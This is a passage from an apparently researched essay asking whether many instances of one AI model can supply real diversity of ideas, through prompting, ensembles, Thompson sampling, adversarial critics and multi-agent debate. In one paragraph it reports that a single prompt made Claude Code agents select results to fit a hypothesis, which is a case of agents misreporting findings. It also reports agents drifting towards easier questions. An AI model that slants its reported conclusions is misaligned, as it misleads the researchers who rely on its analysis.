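The same experiments also indicate how independent the attempts are. On HumanEval, the Think model solved 87.7 per cent of problems at the first attempt and 95.7 per cent within 16 attempts. If every problem were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance of all 16 failing on a problem would be less than one in a hundred trillion. The 4.3 per cent left unsolved must therefore be mostly problems that this model hardly ever gets right, small examples of a blind spot that its instances share. The Instruct model solved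 fewer problems at the first attempt (81.2 per cent) but more within 16 (98.2 per cent), so it was the better choice for a search, though not for a single answer.

Voting among instances had the same limit. Taking the most common of 16 answers added 24 points to the starting model's accuracy on the arithmetic problems and 0.4 points to the Think model's, which had little room to improve. An algebra set allows a fairer comparison, because two models each answered about 49 per cent of its questions correctly without voting. The one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, voting was less accurate than a single answer for every model, because the instances tended to share the misconception.

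### Whether prompting can restore what training removed

Karouzos and colleagues say that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, only when the trained model is answering requests. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request, which happens entirely at inference, raised measured diversity. The two claims appear to contradict each other.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out a chain of thought was itself making the Think models' answers alike. They made the models skip their reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section before the answer. Diversity stayed as low as before on almost every task, with small rises in story writing and instruction following, while accuracy fell by 8 to 32 per cent on the tasks that a program could mark. This is decent evidence that the narrowing is in the weights and not in the format of the answer.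 They did not try rewording the requests, so the general statement about inference goes beyond their experiment.

Schaeffer and colleagues chose five rewordings of the prompt in advance and tried them on 15 models and 12 topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to work out which metaphor most language models would produce and then do something else. All five increased the spread of the answers' embeddings. The poet prompt raised the number of independent directions in which a single model's answers varied from 17.4 to 28.9. Among answers that a labelling model could assign to one idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent under the two strongest rewordings.

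The effective number of ideas rose only slightly, from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be due to chance (the smallest p-value was 0.39). The labelling model also failed to classify 39 to 45 per cent of the answers after these rewordings, up from 20 per cent before, which makes any count of ideas less reliable. Embeddings can spread out because of stranger vocabulary as well as new ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues claim with confidence only that the spread widened and that the favourite idea became less dominant.

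The two findings are compatible. Training can leave a model strongly favouring one answer and rarely choosing a few others, and a prompt can then shift some attempts to those others. If 800 of 1,000 instances would otherwise blame the toxin, an instruction to avoid the obvious cause should move some of them to the virus or the inherited defect. That would divide the effort better, as Kitcher's monarch wanted. Schaeffer and colleagues' results give no reason to think the instruction would add a cause the model had no inclination to consider, and nobody has checked whether a well-worded prompt can restore the variety a model had before post-training. Giving Olmo 3 the same reworded prompts before and after post-training, and counting the distinct ideas, would answer much of this.

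In their revised text, Jiang and colleagues treat prompting and sampling as part of the remedy, but want training to preserve diversity by default so that users don't have to ask for it. For a laboratory that runs a thousand instances, such training would mostly be a convenience, since one engineer can write the instructions for all of them.

### Long conversations

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, found that instances of one model drift a short way and then stop, even though random draws accumulate over a long task. They had three instances talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no topic, roles or goal, and with a memory only of their own conversation, and repeated this three times with each of five models. The vocabulary kept growing until the end, but the meaning of the last 500 rounds remained close to that of the first ten, with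 an average distance of 0.19 between their embeddings, where 0 would mean no change. In a separate comparison matched for topic and length, people in open discussions on Reddit moved further from where they had begun.

None of the thirteen kinds of intervention fixed this reliably. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased one model's vocabulary 36-fold, but its semantic movement within a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Mixing models from different families produced no statistically reliable gain either. Training a model to be diverse made separate conversations differ more, but only because each one had degenerated into repeating its own nonsense.

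A single model talking only to itself levelled off in much the same way, so conformity among speakers cannot fully explain this. Kong and colleagues suspect feedback, in which a model's earlier output becomes its later input and makes the model more likely to repeat itself. They examined one small model closely and found that components that copy earlier sequences grew stronger as the conversation went on.

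The study is weaker evidence about research than its title suggests. It mainly found that the conversations stayed near their starting point. The range of what the instances said within a stretch of conversation shrank by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With three runs per condition, a moderately helpful intervention could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Instances chatting about nothing in particular also receive no facts from outside, whereas an instance investigating a disease gets laboratory results. Kong and colleagues injected unrelated material every 30 rounds without lasting effect, but unlike a failed prediction, unrelated material gives an instance no reason to change its mind.

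### Instances that do research

Evidence from a real research task seems more favorable to the view that instances explore independently. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of social scientists had already studied using identical data. Agents are programs that let a language model write and run code, search the web and complete a project without supervision. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each did the whole study 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. For comparison, Alizadeh and colleagues randomly selected 20 of the human teams.

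Methods varied across the runs. Claude Code produced 1,058 statistical models, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. No model from either agent matched any human model on all 174 methodological choices the study recorded. But the conclusions were much the same, and in all three groups most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two of Claude Code's 20 runs and three of Codex's concluded that immigration reduces support, as did eight of 72 human teams.

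Codex matched the human teams in how many models it ran, but Alizadeh and colleagues' claim that it matches their methodological diversity holds less well for how much those models differed. Two Codex models typically shared 70 per cent of the choices found in either one, compared with about 45 per cent for two models from human teams or from Claude Code. The largest cluster of identical models had 18 copies among the agents and three among the human teams. Although they come from rival companies, the two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled the humans.

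Some of the narrowing was in the choice of data. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10 per cent of Claude Code's runs and 5 per cent of Codex's. If immigration had an effect mainly in Eastern Europe, nearly all of the runs would miss it. In this case the conclusion the runs agreed on is probably right, since the human teams mostly reached it too.

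When the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support, both agents changed their methods but their average estimates hardly moved. By contrast, human teams with anti-immigration views had produced more negative estimates than neutral teams. When the prompt told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's favourable verdicts rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, although its estimates barely changed. Codex's favourable verdicts rose only from 3 to 5. One sentence given to every Claude Code instance was therefore enough to make almost all of their verdicts wrong together, and counting votes among the instances would have hidden the cause.

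In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its ideas. To keep the copies from pursuing "near-identical ideas", the researchers gave each a slightly different starting place. One began with tools for inspecting a model's internals, for instance, and another with changing the weight given to parts of the training data. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that these different directions were critical to the project's success. The task suited a search because a single score showed immediately whether an idea had worked.

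*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a forum post on similar projects, reports that independent reruns converged on the same strategies and the same failure modes, even though a run could in principle unfold in vastly different ways. The shared failures matter more than the shared strategies, because a second run that fails in the same way is a poor check on the first, while runs that choose the same good method only waste some effort. Anthropic's different starting places address the wasted effort. However, people supplied those starting ideas, so the variety among the nine copies came partly from the researchers who wrote the prompts.

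## Can ensembles and deliberately varied priors do better?

Giving instances different instructions takes the fewest resources of any way to make them differ, while training a new model with a different architecture takes among the most. The options in between change progressively more of what produces an answer, but with each one, all the instances still share something.

| What varies | How the members come to differ | What they still have in common |
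|---|---|---|
| Prompt or persona | Each instance reads different instructions | All the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Each copy of a trained model gets some further training | The starting weights, and most of what the model learned from them |
| Random start | Each network begins training from different random weights | Data, architecture and training method |
| Data | Each network learns from different examples | Architecture, method, and any error that all the sources repeat |
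| Architecture | Each network calculates its answers differently | Usually the data, and the designer's idea of which differences matter |

### Personas and mixtures of models

In many AI systems, several copies of one model take roles such as programmer, tester and reviewer, and pass work to one another. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that one instance can play all the roles in turn. A program adds each role's instructions to the end of a single conversation, and the model carries on from there. The proof is short. Suppose the tester would read the same text under either arrangement. The same model, given the same text and the same random draws, produces the same next message, and therefore the same message after that, until the work is finished. (The proof also assumes that tools return the same results each time, and that the choice of the next role depends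 only on what the conversation contains.)

In the paper's experiments, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini, a single instance did about as well as the role-playing copies on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning tasks, and it cost less because it did not have to process the shared text again for each role. So any gain from these workflows seems to come from breaking a task into steps, which one instance can do alone. The result doesn't cover instances that an operator keeps apart, such as a reviewer that never sees the author's reasoning. The experiments also ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all random variation between copies.

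Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared the top of the table directly with the bottom. They built groups of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 agents from three small models by different developers (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and tested them on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. Some groups had personas, such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician". The figures below are each kind of group's best accuracy at any size.

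| Group | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Three models, one prompt | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Three models, different personas | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, and varied groups at about eight. Two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7 per cent when voting, more than 16 identical agents (65.3 per cent). Personas added about half a point to a group running on one model but more than five points to a group running on three. Personas may help more when the members' errors already differ, but Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

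One weakness of the comparison is that the single-model rows average three groups, one for each model, and so include the weakest model. An operator who knows which model is best would want to compare the mixture with 16 copies of that one.

Yang and colleagues also propose a way to count a group's distinct lines of reasoning without knowing the right answers. They convert each agent's answer into an embedding, put the similarities between all pairs into a matrix, scale it so its eigenvalues add up to 1, and calculate 2^H, where H is the entropy of those eigenvalues. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the count is 1.38. The count would be 1 if the answers were identical and 2 if their similarity were 0.

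When agents voted on a set of school science questions, identical agents had a count of 1.20. Giving them personas raised the count to 1.35 and accuracy by 0.2 points. Mixing models raised the count only to 1.25 but accuracy by 2.5 points. A count based on embeddings mainly captures how much the outputs differ, not whether the agents make independent errors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure tracks differences in meaning rather than differences that bear on the task.

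In Yang and colleagues' theory, if each distinct line of reasoning uncovers any given piece of missing evidence with probability α, then K of them leave, on average, at most (1 − α)^K of the uncertainty. With α at 0.3, five leave at most 17 per cent and ten leave at most 3 per cent. This is more optimistic than it may appear, because the model assumes that every piece of evidence has the same independent chance of turning up with each line of reasoning, which rules out shared blind spots. They call these assumptions idealised and leave open whether their experimental results extend to larger models.

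### Training several networks

Researchers studied the cases in the middle of the table years earlier, mostly with image classifiers. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed training about five networks of the same design on the same data and averaging their predictions. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. The ensemble estimated its own uncertainty well and was less confident about unfamiliar kinds of input. Giving each network a different random resample of the data made the results worse, because a resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples.

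In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) explained why a random start matters so much, using a picture called the loss landscape. Every possible setting of the weights is a location, and the network's error there is the height of the ground. Training moves downhill from a random location and ends in one of many valleys. Fort and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starts with networks made by altering one trained network's weights in four ways. They measured how often two networks gave different labels to the same image, and adjusted for accuracy because poor networks disagree just by making haphazard mistakes.

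Networks trained from different starting points disagreed far more than altered copies of similar accuracy. An altered copy could have quite different weights and still make nearly the same predictions as the original, because it stayed in the same valley. The gap in disagreement was wider for harder problems and more powerful networks. But all of these networks learned from the same labelled images, so if the labellers had called every wolf a husky, every network would have learned to do the same.

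Deep ensembles are widely regarded as the best practical way to estimate uncertainty, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). But developers now usually start from an already trained model, which removes most of the benefit that Fort and colleagues found. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) report that copies fine-tuned from one model end up in the same valley and have limited diversity. Exploring that valley more thoroughly improved the ensemble somewhat, but copies that left it lost the benefits of the original training. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) notes the same problem with BERT, an early language model. Combining copies fine-tuned with different random seeds tends to bring only marginal gains, and adding enough noise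 to the weights to make the copies differ also makes them less accurate.

A thousand fine-tuned copies of one superintelligence would therefore probably resemble Fort's altered networks more than his separately started ones. Most of this evidence comes from small models and light fine-tuning. Current post-training is much heavier, so it may make copies differ more from one another, but the Olmo 3 results showed that it also makes each copy's answers less varied.

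Ensembles gain more when their members differ from an earlier stage of training. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) found that when a task offers few examples, an ensemble works better if its members' earlier training used different seeds, subsets of the data or network sizes. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared models whose training methods differed to varying degrees. The more the methods differed, the less the models' errors coincided and the more an ensemble improved on its members.

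*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), however, reports that ensembles of large image classifiers consistently got worse when they were trained together with a term that rewards disagreement. The members lost more accuracy than their disagreement gained back, which violated Krogh and Vedelsby's condition that the members' own errors must not grow. So a designer has to get disagreement from capable models by training them differently, rather than by rewarding it directly.

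*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) names cost as the main drawback of deep ensembles and notes that people often use them only with moderate-sized models trained from scratch. Each new random start requires another full training run, so the developer of a very large model might afford a thousand personas but only two or three separate starts.

A majority vote among very different models may be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that such a vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5 per cent correctly. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The study attributes the vote's lower accuracy to these shared errors, though weaker models outvoting the best one would have a similar effect.

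At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Some of that is luck, since 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right option. But such a group could be more useful in a search than its best member.

### Dividing effort without disagreement

Unlike ensembles, which try to make their members differ, Thompson sampling divides effort among members that agree completely. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for comparing two medical treatments. Each patient's chance of getting a treatment equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the better one.

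Suppose 1,000 instances all give hypothesis A a probability of 90 per cent and hypothesis B 10 per cent. If each works on the hypothesis it considers most likely, all will work on A, like Kitcher's chemists. If each instead draws a random number between 0 and 1 and works on B when the number is below 0.1, about 100 will work on B (usually between 80 and 120), although every instance still thinks A is nine times as likely.

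The division then follows the evidence. Suppose the first results are four times as likely if B is true. The odds on A fall from 9:1 to 9:4, B's probability rises to 31 per cent, and a new draw assigns about 310 instances to B. A second batch like the first would raise B's probability to 64 per cent. If the first results had favoured A by the same factor, the odds on A would have risen to 36:1, and a new draw would have assigned only about 27 instances to B. The minority lasts as long as the question is open, which is what Zollman wanted from transient diversity, without requiring any instance to be stubborn.

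Dividing workers in proportion to promise can come close to the best possible split. In the earlier example, where the toxin was four times as promising as the virus, workers found the cause 49.7 per cent of the time under the best split. Under the proportional split, with 800 of the 1,000 workers on the toxin and 200 on the virus, they find it 48.6 per cent of the time. Unlike Kitcher's monarch, someone using the proportional rule doesn't need to estimate how quickly extra workers help.

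Thompson's rule needs a probability for each hypothesis, but a neural network usually gives only a prediction. Researchers therefore use an ensemble as a substitute, treating each member as one draw from a range of beliefs. Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer pointed out a flaw in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If every result so far has been zero, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, including where nobody has looked.

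They fixed this by building each member from two networks and adding the networks' outputs together. One network learns, while the other keeps its random initial weights. Training adjusts the learning network until the sum fits the results. The members then agree where there are data, but elsewhere each still makes its own arbitrary predictions, some of which will be optimistic enough to lead a member to explore there.

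One of their tests was a grid where only one long sequence of moves leads to the reward. An agent that moves at random needs about 2^N attempts to find a sequence of N steps, or roughly a million for 20 steps. As the grid grew, ensembles with the fixed random networks performed much better than ensembles without them.

No designer has to think of these opinions in advance, which is an advantage over personas. But they all concern a fixed set of possible moves. A random prior can make an agent overestimate the value of an unexplored corner of the grid, but it can't add a new kind of move.

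In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Maria Dimakopoulou and Benjamin Van Roy argue that a group of agents exploring at once and sharing their results needs adaptivity, commitment and diversity. Adaptive agents respond to new results, including each other's. Committed agents keep to a plan long enough to complete it, and diverse agents divide up what there is to learn.

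Simpler rules lack one or more of these. If every instance follows the most likely hypothesis, there is no diversity. If each instance makes a new random draw every day, about 100 will be working on B on any given day, but they won't be the same instances from day to day. While B stays at 10 per cent, an instance that starts on B has a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing B again on each of the next nine days, so none could finish a two-week experiment. If each instance draws once and never reconsiders, the group ignores what it learns.

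Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution, seed sampling, gives each agent a random seed that it keeps throughout. The seed and the shared evidence determine what the agent does. With two hypotheses, the seed can be the number each instance drew at the start. When B's probability rises from 10 to 31 per cent, instances with numbers below 0.1 stay on B, those between 0.1 and 0.31 move to B, and the rest stay on A. About 210 of the 1,000 instances switch. If all of them had drawn again, about 350 would have switched, including roughly 70 that would have dropped B even though its probability had risen.

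### The hypothesis nobody has formulated

Suppose the truth is a third hypothesis, C, which no instance can formulate. Then no random number can assign an instance to C. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by how well it predicted the evidence, and because C's prior is zero, no evidence can raise its probability.

The evidence may not even show that something is wrong. If A and B both gave an experimental result a probability of one in a thousand, the odds between them would stay at 9 to 1, and 900 instances would keep working on A. A careful designer would also track how badly the leading hypotheses predict, and might reserve 5 per cent of the probability for "neither", which would assign 50 instances to look for another hypothesis. But nobody can calculate how likely a result would be under an unspecified hypothesis, and those 50 instances would draw their ideas from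 the same weights as the other 950.

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford made this argument about human science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) and called it the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues that scientists have often failed to consider it, even when the evidence of the day supported the missing theory about as well as the accepted one.

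Stanford's main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin proposed in 1868 that cells all over a parent's body shed particles that gather in the reproductive organs and build the matching parts of the child. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. August Weismann did, but he believed that cells become different by receiving different portions of this material. He missed the possibility that every cell keeps all of it and different cells use different parts.

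Samuel Ruhmkorff argued against Stanford in 2011 that one scientist's failure to think of an alternative doesn't show that science as a whole will fail to. Darwin's case partly supports him, since Darwin's cousin Francis Galton published a theory of shared inherited material in 1875. Weismann's case supports him less, because biologists took decades to establish that cells generally keep the full set of hereditary material. Michael Devitt, another critic, argued the same year that scientific methods have improved so much that old failures are a poor guide to present ones. Stanford later replied that professional training, peer review and large funded projects have made science more conservative, and so more likely to miss alternatives than it was in Darwin's day.

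Human communities don't reliably escape the problem, but they sometimes do when someone with a different background joins. A thousand instances of one system include no outsider like Galton unless someone trains one.

### One adviser for everyone

Newcomers might help less if they all consulted the same AI system. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 researchers working on a problem with 20 yes-or-no choices, which stood for their beliefs, tools and methods. The value of each choice depended on five others, so a change that helped one researcher could hurt another. In each round, a researcher might copy a better-performing colleague, try changing one choice at random, or consult an AI adviser about the last four choices.

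One version of the adviser gave everyone part of a solution from the community's best performers. A personalised version tried all 16 combinations of the four choices and recommended the best one for each researcher. The simulation measured diversity as the average share of choices on which two researchers differed.

The impersonal adviser often helped at first, but diversity fell quickly and the community settled on a mediocre solution. When researchers rarely consulted the personalised adviser, they stayed about as diverse as a community without AI and found better solutions, but when they consulted it often, they also settled too early.

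The reason is clearest in the version where consulting the adviser replaced a researcher's own exploration. At the low setting, researchers explored in about 56 per cent of rounds and consulted the adviser in 19 per cent. At the high setting, these figures were reversed. Once a researcher had the best combination of the four choices, further consultations helped little but still used up rounds. A community in which only half the researchers had the adviser did best at the high setting, because those without it kept exploring. But on a more complicated problem, where each choice depended on ten others, frequent use of the personalised adviser still helped.

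The adviser here is a few lines of code, so the results are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would recommend. They show, however, that tailored advice can differ from person to person and still come from a narrow range. The adviser never suggested changing any of the other 16 choices, so progress on those depended on the researchers' own exploration and copying.

### Telling agents to leave the mainstream

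In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried to get variety from AI research agents by organising them as a community. Their environment, Station, has rooms where agents run experiments, publish papers and write to one another. Each run had six agents: three on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Agents begin with different research styles, such as analytical or creative. New agents work alone for their first 20 ticks, and every agent gets one turn per tick.

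Every 50 ticks, each agent has to review its own work in the role of an outside expert, using a prompt drawn at random from a set of eleven. Under the diversity prompt, the agent is supposed to identify assumptions that "everyone" relies on without questioning, consider how it could "deviate from the mainstream", and then challenge at least one of those assumptions by experiment. Under another prompt, it is supposed to adopt the research taste of a leading figure in the field and keep it after the next failed experiment, which in effect gives it a deliberately varied prior.

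One agent supervises the others but may not suggest research topics. Its main job is to make them stick to their chosen directions for at least 60 ticks, a commitment similar to the one in seed sampling.

Du and Chung gave the agents the research questions of three recent papers about AI models, without the findings or internet access. They had divided each paper's main findings into ten to twelve parts. Station recovered 62.7 per cent of these parts on average. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a lead agent delegates work to others, recovered 15.4 per cent, and versions of a system called AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4 and 20.6 per cent. On the one task where Du and Chung removed both the supervisor and the reviews, Station's score fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent. That was still about three times the best rival's score on the task, so most of Station's advantage there came from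 something other than the supervisor and reviews. Du and Chung don't attribute the advantage to decentralisation, because the systems also differed in their workflows and their mixtures of models.

Nobody has measured the effect of the diversity prompt by itself. The three runs on that task included 92 reviews, so if the prompts came up equally often, only about eight used it. After 71.7 per cent of the reviews, the agents deepened or checked the work they were already doing. The clearest effect was that agents stayed with their projects longer, for 67 ticks on average compared with 55.5 without the two mechanisms. GPT-5.5 wrote every review, whichever model the agent normally ran on, because Du and Chung found it more rigorous and neutral. Agents running on models from three developers therefore all got their advice on which assumptions to question from the same model.

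The agents did diverge from the human researchers, but often not in useful ways. An author of one of the original papers rated 24 of their proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 18 of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5 because they focused on minor details. An author may undervalue work unlike her own, but Du and Chung also saw agents drift towards easier questions. In a study of how networks remember information, the agents spent much of their effort improving memory scores, which gave them clear feedback, and rarely explained how the networks forget.

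Station also worked on two questions without a reference paper, one of them about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait such as a fondness for cats from another model's lists of numbers. The agents found that the trait transferred best when the part of the model being adjusted was medium-sized, and a human team independently reported the same result. Later work by Lawrence Feng showed that the pattern disappears with enough training data and a learning rate tuned to each size, so the agents and the human team had agreed on a result that depended on how both had set up the training.

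## Can internal adversarial teams replace real dissent?

A designer can also set the instances of one system against one another. For example, one instance might propose, with evidence, that a toxin in a well causes a disease. A second, instructed to attack the proposal, might reply that several patients never drank from the well. A third then revises or drops the proposal, and the cycle repeats. Some process has to decide whether each attack succeeded, but even a perfect judge can only assess the objections that the attacker raises.

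A critic can find a flaw in a hypothesis with only the proposal and enough knowledge to check it, but to produce a rival, it has to think of an explanation that nobody has put forward. If the critic shows that the toxin can't account for some patients, the group has one fewer hypothesis but may be no closer to suspecting a bacterium in supposedly sterile tissue.

In management research, devil's advocacy means that someone attacks the group's plan, while dialectical inquiry means that someone builds a second plan from opposing assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two in 25 groups working on a complex, loosely defined planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer to produce plans. This small study of business-style planning only weakly suggests that criticism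 does more to improve an idea's assumptions than to speed up the search for an alternative.

Critics with the same weights as the proposer can still find many flaws. Suppose 30 of every 100 proposals contain a serious mistake, 20 through carelessness and 10 through an error in the weights about how to interpret a certain blood test. A critic that catches 90 per cent of the careless mistakes and none of the misinterpretations reduces the 30 to 12. A second critic reduces them to about 10, and adding more critics of the same kind cannot reduce them below 10. The first critic removes 60 per cent of the mistakes, which would look like proof that the method works.

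### Voices in one line of reasoning

Some models seem to stage such debates without being told to. Reasoning models write a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that training for correct answers leads models to write this trace as a conversation between different perspectives. Evans and his colleagues base their claim that internal debates account for part of these models' accuracy on this research.

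Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to two related models with ordinary post-training, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for signs of conversation in the reasoning traces. After controlling for the problem and the length of the trace, DeepSeek-R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain a question and its answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a switch of perspective. For QwQ compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, the gaps were 46 and 38 points. QwQ's traces were also 29 points more likely to contain an open conflict between perspectives, but Kim and colleagues do not list such an increase for DeepSeek-R1.

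They asked Gemini how many perspectives each trace contained. For each perspective, Gemini filled in a ten-question personality test and described its expertise. It also assigned every fragment of the text to one of the perspectives. In the trace for a chemistry problem, it found five, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. The perspectives in the reasoning models' traces differed more from one another in expertise and in four of five personality traits. The increase was largest for neuroticism and agreeableness, which fits a conversation in which speakers challenge each other. The perspectives differed less in conscientiousness.

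Kim and colleagues checked this method on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers followed the true numbers closely (a rank correlation of 0.86). It assigned 82 per cent of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. Its estimates of how much the speakers' expertise varied matched their biographies less closely (a correlation of 0.55). So Gemini can tell voices apart, but a play with several characters would pass the same test even though one person wrote it. The debates provided no check on the personality scores.

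Kim and colleagues then tested whether conversation causes better reasoning. They used a method that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to be active in a particular kind of text, and then strengthens or weakens one feature while the model writes. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". The model then played Countdown, a number puzzle in which the player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

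The doubling is impressive, but more frequent checking could explain it. With the feature strengthened, the model also compared its results with the target almost six more times per puzzle on average. A model that keeps interrupting itself will check more sums, which doesn't require a second perspective. Suppressing the feature made all four kinds of conversational behaviour less common but lowered accuracy by only about three points, so the model's ordinary performance does not seem to have depended much on those behaviours.

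Training experiments give stronger evidence that the conversational form helps. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model without post-training, to solve Countdown puzzles, rewarding correct answers and, to a lesser extent, correct formatting. Over 250 steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent. Questions and conflicts became more common in its reasoning traces although neither was rewarded, and by step 120 the traces contained two distinct voices that referred to themselves as "we".

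In another version, the researchers first trained copies of the model on worked solutions to the same problems, written either as a conversation or as a monologue. After 40 steps of reward training, the copy that had seen conversations was right about 38 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the other. In a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the scores after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. Both copies had seen correct solutions, so the format probably made the difference. Conversation may mainly speed up learning, though, since the Qwen model that had seen no worked solutions eventually caught up with the one trained on conversations.

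None of these measurements shows whether the voices make independent errors, because differences in personality and expertise are only differences in output. The voices may even be less independent than parallel instances, because each one continues from what the others have written. Kim and colleagues noticed that reconciliation between the voices hardly increased during training, and suggest that the approaches "compete rather than forming an effective ensemble".

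A direct test would be to stop the trace each time the voice changed and ask for an answer. If the sceptical checker and the voice it was checking tended to be wrong on the same problems, more often than the difficulty of the problems would explain, the checker would be a poor substitute for an outside critic. The human equivalent is the casino player's second guess, which helped, but less than a stranger's guess would have.

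### Debate with equal computation

In the usual form of debate between instances, each one answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. After a few rounds, the instances vote or a judge chooses the final answer. Debate takes more computation than a single answer, so a fair comparison must give any method it is compared with a similar amount.

The alternative to debate that uses the least compute is chain of thought, which tells one instance to reason step by step. Another is self-consistency, in which several instances reason separately and the most common answer is chosen. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared both with five published debate methods, using four models and nine sets of questions on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. No debate method significantly outperformed chain of thought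 in more than 20 per cent of the 36 combinations of model and question set. Self-consistency usually did better still, including when it used about as much text as the debates.

Debate looked better in earlier research because it was compared with weak baselines. In 34 of 45 comparisons using GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a single instance that simply gave its answer, but telling that instance to think step by step was often enough to reverse the result.

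The method closest to an assigned attacker did worst. In it, an "angel" argues for an answer and a "devil" argues against it before a judge. It never significantly beat chain of thought, in which a single model reasons step by step. On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 51.9 per cent with the angel and devil and 72.9 per cent with chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues found that this method and two others corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones. An attacker that must always object will object to correct answers too. Earlier research had found this method's roles unbalanced, so the result may partly reflect a poor design.

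One of their transcripts shows that a debate can contain little argument. Asked how someone having fun feels, two instances answered "pleasure" and one answered "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched, which made "laughter" the majority answer. One instance gave as a reason for choosing "laughter" that another had already chosen it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple model of when such exchanges help. Let p be the share of instances that are right, c the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong one, and e the chance that it misleads a right one. Each round changes p by

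(1 − p)c − pe,

so the share moves towards c/(c + e) and stops there. If c is 20 per cent and e is 10 per cent, the stopping point is two thirds. A group that starts with 60 per cent right improves to 62 per cent after one round, but a group that starts with 80 per cent right falls to 76. The better the instances already are, the more discussion has to favour the truth in order to help. An outside check that blocks most bad changes, such as a laboratory test or a program that runs the code, raises the stopping point towards 100 per cent.

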